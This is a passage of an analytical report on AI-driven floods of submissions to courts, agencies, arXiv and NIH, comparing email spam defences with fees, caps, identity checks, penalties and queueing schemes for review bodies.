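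In 2024 researchers at the laboratory tested language models on questions about real impact statements. The models did better when software first retrieved the relevant passages than when they received the whole document, and many handled yes-or-no questions better than open-ended ones. Today's models are far stronger, so those scores are a poor guide to current accuracy. Questions with known answers also don't test the most important skill in a review, which is noticing what the statement leaves out.

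### Nuclear licences

Nuclear applications were very long well before chatbots existed. NuScale's application for approval of its small reactor design ran to about 12,000 pages, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took nearly three and a half years to complete its technical review. At five minutes a page, reading the application once takes 1,000 hours, or less than two weeks for a team of 20 dividing up the pages. Reviewers spend most of the time checking calculations, asking the company questions and waiting for the answers.

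In July 2025 Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced that they would use AI to draft the engineering and safety reports that applicants need for nuclear construction permits and operating licences, and that people would check the drafts. This could save applicants a lot of writing, and it could help the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if the documents became more consistent. It could also make applications longer, but the NRC charges applicants for its staff's time, at around $300 an hour for most. If AI adds 1,000 pages and each takes ten minutes to review, the applicant pays about $50,000 more. This is trivial compared with the cost of a reactor, but it helps to pay for the review. People who object to planning applications in England pay no such fee.

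The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 strategic plan for AI covers the commission's own use of AI as well as its use in nuclear plants. Pressure to use it has grown since May 2025, when President Trump ordered the commission to set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors. A legal deadline without enough staff can leave an office with little choice but to delegate work to AI. Using AI to search old safety reports is fairly low-risk, since an engineer can open the report and check. A model's judgement that a cooling system is adequate is much harder to verify without redoing the analysis.

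### Where the years go

Environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took 4.5 years on average, by the White House's count, and half took more than 3.5 years. Nearly three fifths of the time passed before the draft came out, and about a third, averaging about 17 months, passed between the draft and the final statement.

Suppose officials spend three of those months reading and sorting comments. A tool that saves 90% of this time shortens the whole review by 2.7 months, or 5%. Drafting with AI could save more, because it also helps in the longer period before the draft. But if biologists have to survey nesting birds in spring, a project that misses one spring has to wait for the next. Finishing a chapter early also doesn't shorten negotiations with landowners, tribes and other agencies.

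Lawsuits can add years more. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster permitting, studied NEPA cases that reached federal appeals courts between 2013 and 2022. On average, the cases ended 4.2 years after the agency published its review, although agencies won about 80% of them. Most reviews never reach an appeals court, so this delay isn't typical. But the prospect of a lawsuit gives agencies a reason to write more and to study every effect an opponent might mention.

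### The Seven County decision

The Supreme Court weakened that reason in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The case concerned a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal Surface Transportation Board had produced an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, but a lower court found it inadequate, partly because the board had not fully examined the effects of more drilling in the basin and more refining elsewhere.

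The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent. It held that judges must defer substantially to agencies on how much detail to include in a statement, and that the board did not have to study the effects of separate projects such as oil wells and refineries. It added that courts need not overturn a project's approval because of a flawed statement unless there is reason to think the agency might have decided differently without the flaw.

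The decision gives agencies less reason to use AI to draft hundreds of extra pages as protection against lawsuits, because they can now leave out distant effects if they explain why. It also makes long objections less useful. Suppose an opponent uses AI to find 100 possible gaps in an environmental impact statement, and each has an independent 1% chance of overturning the approval. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If courts' deference to the agency reduces the chance for each gap to 0.1%, the total falls to under 10%.

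A short objection about the project itself keeps most of its value after *Seven County*. If a resident shows that the planned track crosses a town's only source of drinking water, and the agency overlooked this, the omission might well have changed the decision. An invented study in an AI-drafted chapter could also still get an approval overturned if the agency's main conclusion rested on it. Opponents who mainly want delay lose less from the ruling than it might seem, because a weak lawsuit can hold up a project's financing until a judge dismisses it. The ruling also interprets only NEPA, and a project may need permits under other laws, such as those on clean water and endangered species, which, unlike NEPA, can forbid harm.

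## Email spam as a precedent

Email users had to deal with a flood of easily produced messages long before planning offices did. Sending an email has cost almost nothing since the 1990s, yet people still use email because software checks nearly every message before a person sees it. Spam therefore looks like a case in which easily produced writing led to automated screening and hardly anyone objected.

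### What 350 million emails earned

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured what spam earns by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked computers. They changed the links in spam that Storm was already sending, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of an online pharmacy. Over 26 days they counted:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347.6 million |
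| Emails that a mail server accepted | about 82.7 million |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 |
| Visits to the purchase page | 28 |

The copy took no money, so the researchers counted the 28 visits to the purchase page as sales. Those sales would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $8 per million emails, and the spammer would probably have had to share that with the pharmacy. Hired spammers charged a little under $80 per million, so the campaign would have lost money if the pharmacy had hired them. Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's owners ran the campaign themselves. They estimate that all of Storm's pharmacy spam brought in about $3.5 million a year, but warn against applying their rates to other campaigns.

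With margins this thin, a defence that only halves the number of messages that arrive, or slightly raises the cost of sending them, still makes some campaigns unprofitable.

### Blocklists and word counts

The original defence was to complain to the spammer's internet provider. In *Stopping Spam*, Graham (2003) notes that spammers expected to lose their accounts and had new ones ready, although they still lost something with each closure.

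A blocklist contains the internet addresses of computers that have recently sent spam. A mail server can check it automatically and refuse a connection from a listed computer before receiving any text. Kanich and colleagues followed one blocklist and found that 81% of the hijacked computers in the Storm network that reported on their deliveries appeared on it at some point. Those that were listed only after receiving their spamming orders appeared after a median of an hour and a half. Spammers got round blocklists by hijacking more computers. Blocklists also block mail from innocent people who share a provider with spammers.

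Bayesian filters judge the text instead. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, started with about 4,000 spam emails and 4,000 genuine ones and counted how often each word occurred in both. If a word occurs *s* times per spam email and *g* times per genuine one, its spam probability is:

*p* = *s* / (*s* + 2*g*)

Graham doubled *g* to make the filter less likely to catch genuine mail. For an email with two telling words, the probabilities combine as follows:

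*P* = *p*₁*p*₂ / [*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)]

In Graham's mail, "sex" had a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99. An email containing both has a combined spam probability of 0.9603 / (0.9603 + 0.0003), or 99.97%. Replacing "sexy" with a word that rarely occurs in spam, with a probability of 0.03, would lower the result to 50%. Graham's filter combined the probabilities of the 15 words furthest from a neutral 0.5 and treated any email above 0.9 as spam.

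The formula assumes that half of all mail is spam and that words occur independently. The second assumption is false for "sex" and "sexy", so 99.97% is too confident, but the filter still classifies the email correctly if its score falls on the right side of 0.9. The filter also learns each user's vocabulary. Graham wrote about the programming language Lisp, so emails containing the word "Lisp" were much more likely to get through his filter.

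In *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003), Graham reported that his spam filter had missed four of about 1,750 spam emails in a month. It had wrongly caught five of about 7,740 genuine emails up to then, or 0.06%. An earlier filter by two other researchers had wrongly caught 1.16% of genuine emails, a rate Graham thought many people would find unacceptable even for private email.

Graham hoped that good filters would end spam by making it unprofitable. Instead, spammers wrote software that made every message slightly different, and they sent more. By 2008 they were sending an estimated 120 billion messages a day, but few reached anyone's inbox. In Kanich and colleagues' test accounts, Gmail let through about one in 15,000 of the pharmacy emails.

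### Judging the sender

A spammer can change the text of an email at will, so providers also check who sent it. The sender's address is as easy to fake as a return address on an envelope. Three standards make faking harder:

- With SPF, the owner of a domain such as example.com publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- With DKIM, the sending server adds a digital signature, which the receiving server checks against a key that the domain's owner has published.
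- With DMARC, the receiving server checks that the verified domain matches the one the reader sees, and the owner says what should happen to mail that fails.

A fraudster can register a new domain and pass all three checks. The checks are useful mainly because they let a provider keep a reliable record of each domain, such as how often recipients mark its mail as spam. A new domain has no good record, and a bad record makes the sender's future mail less likely to be delivered. A programming course on the cryptocurrency site Nakamoto says that a few large providers with huge amounts of data brought most spam under control through machine learning and such reputation systems.

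Since February 2024, Gmail has set stricter rules for anyone who sends its users more than 5,000 messages a day, and Yahoo has similar rules for bulk senders. These senders must authenticate their mail, let people unsubscribe from marketing with one click, and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. People sending personal email have far fewer requirements to meet.

Another defence is to press banks and card networks to stop handling payments for goods advertised in spam. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), many of the Spamalytics researchers bought such goods and traced the card payments. A handful of banks handled payments for about 95% of the advertised medicines, counterfeit goods and software. Losing a bank can hurt spammers more than losing a website, because a seller can replace a blocked website within hours, but finding another bank willing to take the payments is much harder.

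### Postage paid in computing time

Before most of these defences existed, *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed making the sender's computer solve a puzzle for each message. Solving it would take perhaps ten seconds, and the recipient's computer would check the answer in a hundredth of a second. One of the proposed puzzles is to find a square root modulo a large prime. For example, 6 is a square root of 13 modulo 23, because 6 × 6 = 36, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. Finding a root modulo a 1,024-bit prime takes about a thousand multiplications, while checking it takes one.

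Dwork and Naor wanted to let users exempt friends by listing them, and to let legitimate bulk senders pay a fee for a shortcut through the puzzle. Adam Back proposed a similar scheme in 1997 without knowing of their work. *Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes how the sender tries random numbers until a scrambling function, applied to the number and the recipient's address, gives a result that starts with enough zeros. Getting twenty binary zeros takes about a million attempts on average, and each additional zero doubles the work. The recipient checks the resulting token with one calculation and keeps a list of used tokens so that nobody can reuse one.

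Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They did it in two ways:

1. Suppose a spammer buys computers. Each costs about $1 a day to run and has to earn another $1 for the spammer's labour. If advertisers pay 0.1 cents per email, the highest price spammers had charged in the past, the computer has to send 2,000 a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a puzzle has to take at least 43 seconds to make spamming unprofitable.
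2. Suppose spammers hijack a million computers instead. People sent about 25 billion genuine emails a day, so keeping spam to 1% of that number means allowing 250 million, or 250 per hijacked computer. Each puzzle then has to take 346 seconds.

The daily limits would have stopped some heavy users from sending all their usual mail, even though an ordinary computer's average of about 60 emails a day, not counting mailing lists, seems well below those limits. In data on about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, the daily limits would have affected between 0.6% and 1.6% of them. Hourly limits would have affected between 5% and 13%, because people send in bursts while a spammer's machines run all night.

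Back objected that the calculation ignored schemes that require proof of work only for the first message to a stranger. Laurie (2004, *3. Proof-of-work analysis*) replied that such schemes might change the numbers but would add many complications. Requiring proof of work only from senders with a bad reputation would also spare most people, but a provider that knows which senders are bad can block them instead.

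### AI-written spam and AI filters

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI was writing at least 51% of spam by April 2025. The figure was 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier. The study used emails that the security company Barracuda had already caught, so the figures don't show how much AI-written spam gets through. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) reports that attackers mainly use AI to correct their English and test different versions of their emails, while their tactics have hardly changed.

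Filters trained on older scams can still recognise many AI-written ones. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) cites a detector trained only on traditional phishing and harmless mail. It scored 91% on 333 AI-written emails aimed at particular people, using a measure that combines the share of scams caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Language models can also do the filtering. *Enhancing Phishing Email Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes using them to judge tone and intent as well as wording, but identifies false positives as a remaining problem.

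The greater danger is personalized scams. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent test emails to about 7,700 people at a university. When software searched the web for each person and wrote a tailored email, 10.0% clicked, compared with 3.9% for generic emails and 24.2% for emails people tailored by hand. The software cost about three cents per email, or $30,000 per million. That is nearly 4,000 times what Storm's pharmacy emails earned per million, so tailoring makes sense only for frauds that bring in far more per victim.

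Smalley (2026) reports in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* that in August 2026 Microsoft found a fraud campaign of more than a million emails, apparently written with AI help, that asked accounts departments for payments of nearly $50,000. One such payment would cover the cost of tailoring all the emails at three cents each. The attackers sent them through several outside services, which may have given the emails a better reputation than a newly registered domain would have.

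Attackers have automated their response to filters as well. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a $6,000 kit that tests scam emails against spam filters and rewrites the blocked ones until they pass. In 2003, Graham predicted that spammers would tune their messages against any filter they could copy, and wanted every user to have a different filter.

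Security companies now recommend adding further layers of defence, which they also sell. Proofpoint argues that AI has weakened filters that rely only on a sender's behaviour (The Hacker News, *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports*, 2026). *AI email security vs. traditional defenses* (Hassan, 2026) also recommends using AI filters alongside the older defences.

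### How a court differs from an inbox

Mail providers have no duty to read or even accept a stranger's email, so they can refuse messages unread, the step in spam filtering that takes the least work. Courts and agencies can't copy that step because they have a duty to consider what they receive.

Wrongly discarding a genuine submission also matters more than losing a genuine email. Someone whose email disappears can telephone, but a claimant may not learn that an appeal has disappeared until the deadline has passed. A filter that wrongly drops 1% of 1,000 genuine submissions loses ten people's cases. Even Graham's false-positive rate of 0.06% would lose about one case in every 1,550.

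Email is also a weaker precedent where junk makes up a smaller share of submissions. Suppose a mailbox receives 9,000 spam emails and 1,000 genuine ones, and a filter catches 99% of the spam but also discards 1% of the genuine emails. It discards 8,910 spam emails and ten genuine ones, so about one discarded email in 900 is a mistake. If a tribunal receives 100 bogus claims and 1,000 genuine ones, a filter with the same error rates discards 99 bogus claims and ten genuine ones. About one discarded claim in 11 is a mistake, and the tribunal still has to read about 90% of the claims.

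Large email providers learn from billions of emails, and users correct them by clicking "report spam". Courts have far fewer examples and may wait a year for an outcome. More data wouldn't fully solve this, because an email is spam largely because its recipient doesn't want it, whereas a claim's validity doesn't depend on whether the judge wants to read it. A weak claim can also look identical to a strong one, especially if the same chatbot wrote both, whereas Graham thought spammers would struggle because a sales pitch doesn't look like ordinary mail.

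Judging the sender also helps less, because most claimants have no track record. Authentication identifies the wrong party when a company submits letters for other people. In the South Coast air dispute, a DKIM signature could have confirmed that CiviClick sent an email, but it couldn't have shown that the resident named in it had agreed.

Finally, spammers have much thinner margins than claimants. The Storm botnet needed more than 12 million emails for each sale, so a tiny extra cost per message could make its spam unprofitable. A puzzle that takes a computer six minutes wouldn't deter a worker who sends one form to claim £2,000 in unpaid wages, or the 1,588 objectors in Manchester if each used their own computer. The cost needed to deter a weak claim would be thousands of times higher than the cost that deters spam.

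### Which defences carry over

The most useful ones apply to organisations that submit in bulk:

| Email defence | Version for a review body | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Closer checks on filers caught inventing sources or people | Usually can't justify refusing someone's next claim unread |
| Text filter | Group near-identical letters and flag missing documents, without discarding anything | Can't judge merit |
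| Authentication | Confirm that the named person agreed to the submission | A real person can still be wrong |
| Reputation | Fewer checks for law firms with a good record | Most claimants have no record |
| Bulk-sender rules | Make campaign platforms register and keep proof of consent | Miss individuals who each use a chatbot |
| Payment pressure | Cut off sellers of forged evidence or invented objectors | Must spare lawful drafting services |

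Rules for bulk senders look the most promising. An agency could ask any platform that sends thousands of comments to keep a record of each person's agreement. The agency could then contact a random sample of those people and, if too many deny writing their comments, check the platform's other comments before relying on them. A resident who writes one letter wouldn't have to do anything extra.

Agencies may have more trouble than Gmail keeping their tests secret, because they often have to explain their decisions. If an agency published a score it used to choose which letters a person reads, a submitter could have a chatbot rewrite a letter until it passed, as the phishing kit does. Publishing a list of required documents is safer, since a claimant who supplies them has done what the agency wanted.

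### Were people forced to accept spam filters?

Individual users could have managed without spam filters, but filtering was the easiest option. Laurie and Clayton estimated that the average user in 2004 received about 80 spam emails and 45 genuine ones a day. At one second each, deleting the spam by hand would have taken less than a minute and a half. Email providers had less choice, because no company could have employed enough people to sort everyone's mail, and few customers would have wanted strangers reading it.

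People accepted the filters and had fairly good reasons to. They could look in the spam folder, correct a mistake or move to another provider. The software usually only sorted the mail, and a person still decided how to answer it. But Graham warned that better filters make the remaining mistakes more dangerous, because users stop checking what the filter has caught. Some providers also reject mail before it reaches any folder, so the recipient has nothing to check.

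Filters pushed spammers to automate their writing, as premise 6 would predict, but ordinary people went on writing their own emails for decades. They had little reason to stop, because a filter that uses someone's contacts and usual vocabulary lets most genuine mail through even if it is clumsily written. Software that ranked claims by how well they were written would put much more pressure on honest people to use a chatbot.

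Email users also chose filters for their own inboxes and benefited from the shorter list of messages. A court that used such a filter would save time, but claimants would suffer from its mistakes, usually without being able to take their cases to a different court. People's acceptance of spam filters is therefore good evidence that they will let machines sort their own mail, but weak evidence that they would let a court's software discard their claims.

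## Fees, caps and identity checks

Review bodies can make submitting harder, limit how much each person sends, or narrow what they have to read, though they can't discard submissions the way a spam filter discards email. Many already do some of this, although Premise 5 is that they can't do any of it acceptably. US federal courts charge plaintiffs $405 to file a case, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, accepts at most six grant applications a year from each lead researcher. Since October 2026, arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, has accepted at most two papers a month from each submitter.

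### How governments responded to 84 surges

Governments responded explicitly in 56% of the 84 surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected. They introduced AI tools in 25% of the cases, added friction in 17% and redesigned the service in 15%. All the redesigns were small, such as a South Korean service for checking whether a court case number is genuine. Some governments only published guidance on using AI.

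Schmitz and colleagues think friction will usually be enough to stop a surge, because it has stopped earlier ones. They also expect it to keep out poorer people and those who struggle with technology. They didn't measure whether any of the government responses in their dataset worked. They say Australia's reintroduced fees for freedom-of-information requests appear effective, but elsewhere in the paper they say Australia has only considered them.

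### Fees and deposits

The Australian government proposed the fees after what it described as a wave of AI-generated requests for official documents. Opposition and crossbench politicians attacked the plan as undemocratic. The effects of a proposal can't be measured, but British figures suggest that such a fee would affect many more people than it needs to. Telford & Wrekin Council received 1,338 requests in a year, up 6%, according to Peters. That is about 76 more than the year before. To deter 76 requests, the council would have to charge everyone, and a resident asking about a local school would probably give up sooner than a company that expects to profit from the documents.

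A substantial fee may not prevent a surge in filings. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* points out that the federal courts' $405 fee is about twice what most state courts charge, yet pro se cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490 in fiscal 2025. Fee waivers don't explain the rise, because the share of pro se plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release. If those shares apply to the yearly totals, the number who paid roughly doubled, from 13,400 to 26,600. Without the fee, even more people might have filed. A $2,000 fee would presumably deter many plaintiffs, including anyone with a good claim worth $1,500.

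In many countries it is illegal to charge for a welfare application. Where fees are legal, a waiver protects people with little money, but someone has to read the waiver requests too. A deposit refunded to people who win is easier on those with good cases than a flat fee. People who request documents neither win nor lose, so an agency would have to find another condition for returning their deposit, such as whether they collect the documents.

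The Netherlands instead targeted firms that object to municipal tax valuations on homeowners' behalf. A reform stopped these firms from collecting fees on certain types of request, Schmitz and colleagues report. Suppose a firm earns €90 for each successful objection and one in three succeeds. It expects €30 per objection, so if AI writes the letter for €2, the firm gains by objecting for every owner who will sign. Without the €90, it loses €2 each time and stops. An owner who hopes to save €50 in tax can still object for free. The reform therefore does little harm to people who can write their own letter, perhaps with a chatbot, but it may leave others without help. Schmitz and colleagues give no figures for objections before and after the reform.

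### Six grant applications a year

NIH announced its cap in July 2025 because some researchers had submitted large numbers of applications, according to UIC's *NIH to Limit AI Use*. Almeida (2026) says one researcher had sent more than 40 in a single round (*NIH Just Capped Grant Applications at Six Per Year*, a grant-writing company's blog post). The limit covers new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, with exceptions for a few grant types (University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132* (2025)). NIH counts by review round, so the allowance for 2026 began with applications due on 25 September 2025 (UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*).

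The cap cuts the most prolific researcher's applications by at least 85%, but it doesn't affect a researcher who sends two a year. How much reading it saves NIH depends on how many people used to send more than six. NIH also refuses applications that AI has substantially developed, according to Norton (2025), and UCSF makes its researchers certify that their applications are their own work. The cap is much easier to enforce than the AI rule because applications are easy to count, but it is hard to tell reliably who came up with the ideas in them.

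### Two papers a month

arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The latter produced almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and volunteer moderators, or about one for every 4.5 papers, by the figures that Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives. Since 1 October, each submitter may send two papers a calendar month and have three active at a time. Gault (2026) quotes the chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, who blames a fairly small proportion of authors for taking up so much of the moderators' time that other people's papers wait days or weeks.

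arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, or about 1% more per day, since October is a day longer. Submissions had grown by an average of nearly 3% a month over the previous two years. The cap may have slowed growth a little or not at all, but one month of data is too little to tell. Total submissions may also be the wrong measure, because the cap has worked even in a record month if the heaviest submitters now send less and everyone else's papers appear sooner.

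Co-authors can easily get around the limit because it applies to whoever submits a paper, not to all its authors. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Five co-authors can submit ten papers a month between them.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the amount of science on the record depend on how much time volunteers have, and that even rejected papers count towards it. She has a point, because the cap applies equally to a productive laboratory and someone who posts junk. But without a cap, the productive laboratory's papers would wait behind the junk. arXiv calls the limit a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools.

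### Why a cap on number does nothing about length

A cap limits the number of submissions but not their length, and it may make them longer. Naito argues that applicants who can send fewer submissions have a reason to put more into each, and that AI lets them add pages with little extra effort. This can happen even if nobody is trying to evade the rule.

Suppose an office is using half its capacity and can't hire. If the number of submissions and the work each one takes both grow by 20% a year, the load grows by 44% a year and exceeds capacity after 1.9 years. If a cap freezes the number of submissions, the load still grows by 20% a year, and the office runs out of capacity after 3.8 years unless submissions also stop getting longer.

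The Decoder reports that Donald Sauve, a 69-year-old representing himself in a Minnesota lawsuit with help from ChatGPT and Claude, filed one complaint and 50 additional documents. Under a cap on lawsuits, all 51 documents would have counted as one lawsuit.

Longer papers might be an improvement on arXiv, where moderators complain about thin papers and about authors who split one study into several. Authors who respond to the cap by recombining those papers save the moderators work.

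### Page limits, prices and forms

US federal appeals courts already limit the length of briefs, and some English councils are considering a word limit for complaints and objections. Such a limit shortens submissions immediately, but it controls only their length. A chatbot can condense a long argument to fit any limit, and the result may be so dense that it takes nearly as long to check. People who write without AI may find the limit harder to meet, since cutting a text well takes effort.

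Patent offices charge for length instead. The European Patent Office charges a fee for each claim after the fifteenth and each page after the thirty-fifth. After it introduced fees for excess claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection, according to research Naito cites. The US office charges for claims beyond twenty but charges little for long descriptions, which have been getting longer for two decades. In 2007 it tried to limit each application to 25 claims, with at most five independent ones (claims that don't build on another), but applicants challenged the rule in court and the office withdrew it in 2009. If an office limits or charges for only one part of an application, applicants tend to shift material to other parts.

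A structured form can limit several features of a submission at once. A worker enters dates, hours and pay, and software can check whether anything is missing. But an easier form may lead more people to submit, and cases that don't fit the boxes need a free-text field, where people can still write long letters unless that field has a limit too.

### Identity checks

A cap per person works only if the body knows who each person is. Otherwise someone can open ten accounts and send ten times as much. Picture puzzles meant to check that visitors are human no longer help, because software can solve them.

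Schmitz and colleagues report that Japanese authorities used a cruder check in a consultation on the national energy plan, blocking some submissions by internet address. Blocking takes little preparation, but an address identifies a connection rather than a person, so a determined sender can switch connections within minutes. A block may also shut out everyone in an office or university that shares the address. Schmitz and colleagues don't report how many comments the block stopped, or how many of those came from genuine residents.

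More than 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity, and Schmitz and colleagues recommend adding it to the most exposed services. It can make applications safer, and also easier because the government can fill in what it already knows. But it excludes people without the right papers or a suitable phone, and it may deter people who want to complain anonymously about an official. It also doesn't prevent real people from each sending one AI-written letter.

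arXiv relies partly on personal recommendation. Since January 2026, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established one, whereas an academic email address used to be enough. An outsider with a good paper may not know anybody to ask. Submissions still reached a record in September, so the rule did not stop the growth, although it may have kept out some of the worst papers.

### Penalties for abuse

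Sauve's first complaint, which was handwritten, demanded $275,000 in damages over his divorce, and the court dismissed it within a month for lack of jurisdiction. He filed the AI-assisted version three months later. Court staff had to read and record every document before Patrick Schiltz, the chief judge of Minnesota's federal district court, dismissed the case in a 14-page ruling. The Decoder and TechSpot both quote his order that any further filings from Sauve would be "shredded without any additional notice".

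The order protects the court from only one man, and only after the court has read his filings. It is about as severe as a limit on access can be. If someone cheats Sauve next year and he has a good claim, the court could destroy it unread. In California, a litigant whom a court has found vexatious (someone who repeatedly files without merit) can still sue without a lawyer if a presiding judge agrees, but a judge then has to spend time on the request. Fines would hardly have worked on Sauve, who is living in his car and says he will use AI to produce better filings.

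Most litigants face little risk of a penalty. A database recorded 52 rulings in February 2026 that found improper use of AI, up from two a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. Federal courts receive about 3,500 pro se cases a month. Even if all 52 rulings had come from those cases and each had carried a $1,000 fine, the average fine would be about $15 a case. A litigant who checks every citation risks nothing, so penalties are more likely to make filings more accurate than to reduce their number, though accuracy would still save work. Judge Vera Scanlon of New York said that pro se litigants' pleadings had improved, but recalled a convincing brief that cited nonexistent cases (Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*).

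arXiv now bans authors for a year if they submit AI-generated material without checking it, TechSpot reports. A critic quoted in Open Access Tracking Project's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) doubts that its staff can police so many papers. A banned author can also post elsewhere. To prevent that, institutions would have to share records of whom they have punished, which Naito rejects as surveillance.

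### Random selection

A lottery requires no judgement and doesn't favour anyone for their writing. Suppose 400 people file cases each week and a tribunal can hear only 100. If it draws 100 at random and keeps the rest for the next draw, the backlog still grows by 300 a week, and only the order of hearings changes. A lottery reduces the work only if the cases not drawn lapse, and a body with a duty to consider every submission can't let them lapse.

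Free entries would also increase the number of submissions. With a one-in-four chance per entry, a person who files the same claim ten times has a 94% chance of at least one success, so the tribunal would need identity checks and a cap as well. Naito suggests lotteries only as a last resort, for submissions whose legal filing date is already safe. This might suit a patent office, where applicants care a great deal about the date and can often wait for the decision, but it wouldn't suit someone facing eviction.

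### Narrowing what must be read

In autumn 2025 arXiv's computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review. According to The Decoder, arXiv had never officially accepted them, but moderators had let them in at their discretion. SocArXiv, a similar site for social science, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Cohen (2026), its director, says the pause was meant to relieve moderators and give the site time to write a policy. The pause must also have kept out some good papers.

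Unlike either site, a court has a duty to read what it receives, but it can narrow that duty. Schiltz wrote that a plaintiff can't hand over hundreds of pages and expect the court to search them for facts that might support the claim. On that view, a page counts only if the plaintiff explains in the complaint why it matters. This is one of the few remedies that make extra length useless to the sender. It is hard on people who can't tell which of their papers matter, and they often have no lawyer. A court could soften the rule by asking each plaintiff to name the five documents that matter most.

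Authorities in Germany and Japan have dismissed consultation responses in batches, at the risk of missing a new fact in one of them.

### Flow-by-Flow

Naito's own proposal, Flow-by-Flow, would limit both the number and length of submissions without anyone judging their content. It starts with a score based on things a computer can count, such as a patent application's claims, pages and cited references. The office divides each count by the median from before AI writing became common, treats any ratio below 1 as 1, and multiplies the results. With equal weights, an application with twice the usual claims, three times the usual pages and half the usual references scores 2 × 3 × 1 = 6, because citing fewer references doesn't offset the extra claims and pages.

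The office also sets a fixed number of review hours, say 100 a week, and any submissions left unfinished wait. An ordinary submission joins the queue directly. One that scores above a threshold, or exceeds the sender's allowance, joins only after a verified person has waited. If the basic wait is two hours, a submission at eight times the threshold requires a 16-hour wait. Naito uses time instead of money because people differ far more in wealth than in the hours they have each day. Naito offers the waiting room only to show that such a scheme is possible, and hopes for something less burdensome.

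A company can pay people to wait. If their time costs $30 an hour and a filing at twice the threshold is worth $10,000, the basic wait would have to exceed 166 hours to deter the company. If the filing were junk worth $50, a basic wait of less than an hour would be enough. Waiting would be hardest on people who are disabled or live far away, and it might not deter someone like Sauve, who has little money but is very persistent.

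The cap on hours guarantees that reviewers never have to rush, but it doesn't keep the queue short. In Naito's simulation, which uses assumed growth rates, load exceeds capacity after a median of five years if the office only adds staff and eight years with the full scheme. If applicants learn within about six years to keep their scores low, the scheme delays overload for longer than extra staff does in fewer than half of the runs. By year ten, half of all demand exceeds capacity with the scheme, compared with 82% without it. Naito therefore recommends starting with verified limits per person and the cap on hours, and trying them on journals and private platforms. A cap on how often someone can go to court would be much harder to justify.

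### The remedies compared

Hardly anyone has measured these effects, so the ratings below are rough judgements.

| Remedy | Speed | Effect on number | Effect on length | Poorer submitters | Legal obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Fast | Falls, mostly low-value claims | None | Excludes some, even with waivers | Often illegal for welfare |
| Refundable deposit | Fairly fast | Falls, mostly weak claims | None | Need cash in advance | Much like fees |
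| Cap per person | Fast if identities are known | Falls if a few people send many | None, or longer | Little effect | Hard to justify in courts |
| Page limit | Fast | None | Falls, but text gets denser | Harder without help | Complex cases need exceptions |
| Structured form | Slow | May rise | Falls | Usually helps | Often needs new law |
| Identity check | Days to years | Stops fakes and duplicates | None | Excludes people without papers | Privacy, anonymous access |
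| Penalties | One case at a time | Small fall | Small fall | Fines hurt them most | Person must be heard first |
| Lottery | Fast | May rise | None | Equal odds per entry | Conflicts with duty to consider |
| Narrower duty to read | Fast for websites, slow for agencies | May fall | Falls | Hard on people without lawyers | Often needs new law |
| Flow-by-Flow | Slow, untested | Limits what enters review | Makes length costly | Waiting burdens some heavily | Rights to a prompt decision |

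### Who sends the volume

Whether a body can limit submissions fairly depends a good deal on how many people send them. Suppose an agency receives 2,000 letters, with 1,000 people sending one each and 20 people sending 50 each. A cap of three per person cuts the total to 1,060 without affecting the people who sent one. If 2,000 people send one letter each, the same cap removes none, and a fee can reduce the total only by deterring some of them.

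arXiv, NIH and the Dutch municipalities had at least some senders of the first kind, and premise 5 is weakest for bodies like them. It is much stronger for courts and benefits offices. Nearly four in five of the AI-like federal complaints in *The New Pro Se* came from people whose names had not appeared before, and the 1,588 Manchester objectors may each have written once. Such bodies can't do much about the number without turning away people who have every right to be heard. They can still limit length. A court that accepted every claim but allowed 30 pages for each, with more by permission, would have spared its staff most of Sauve's 50 documents without shutting him out.

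## Whether faster decisions by courts bring more cases

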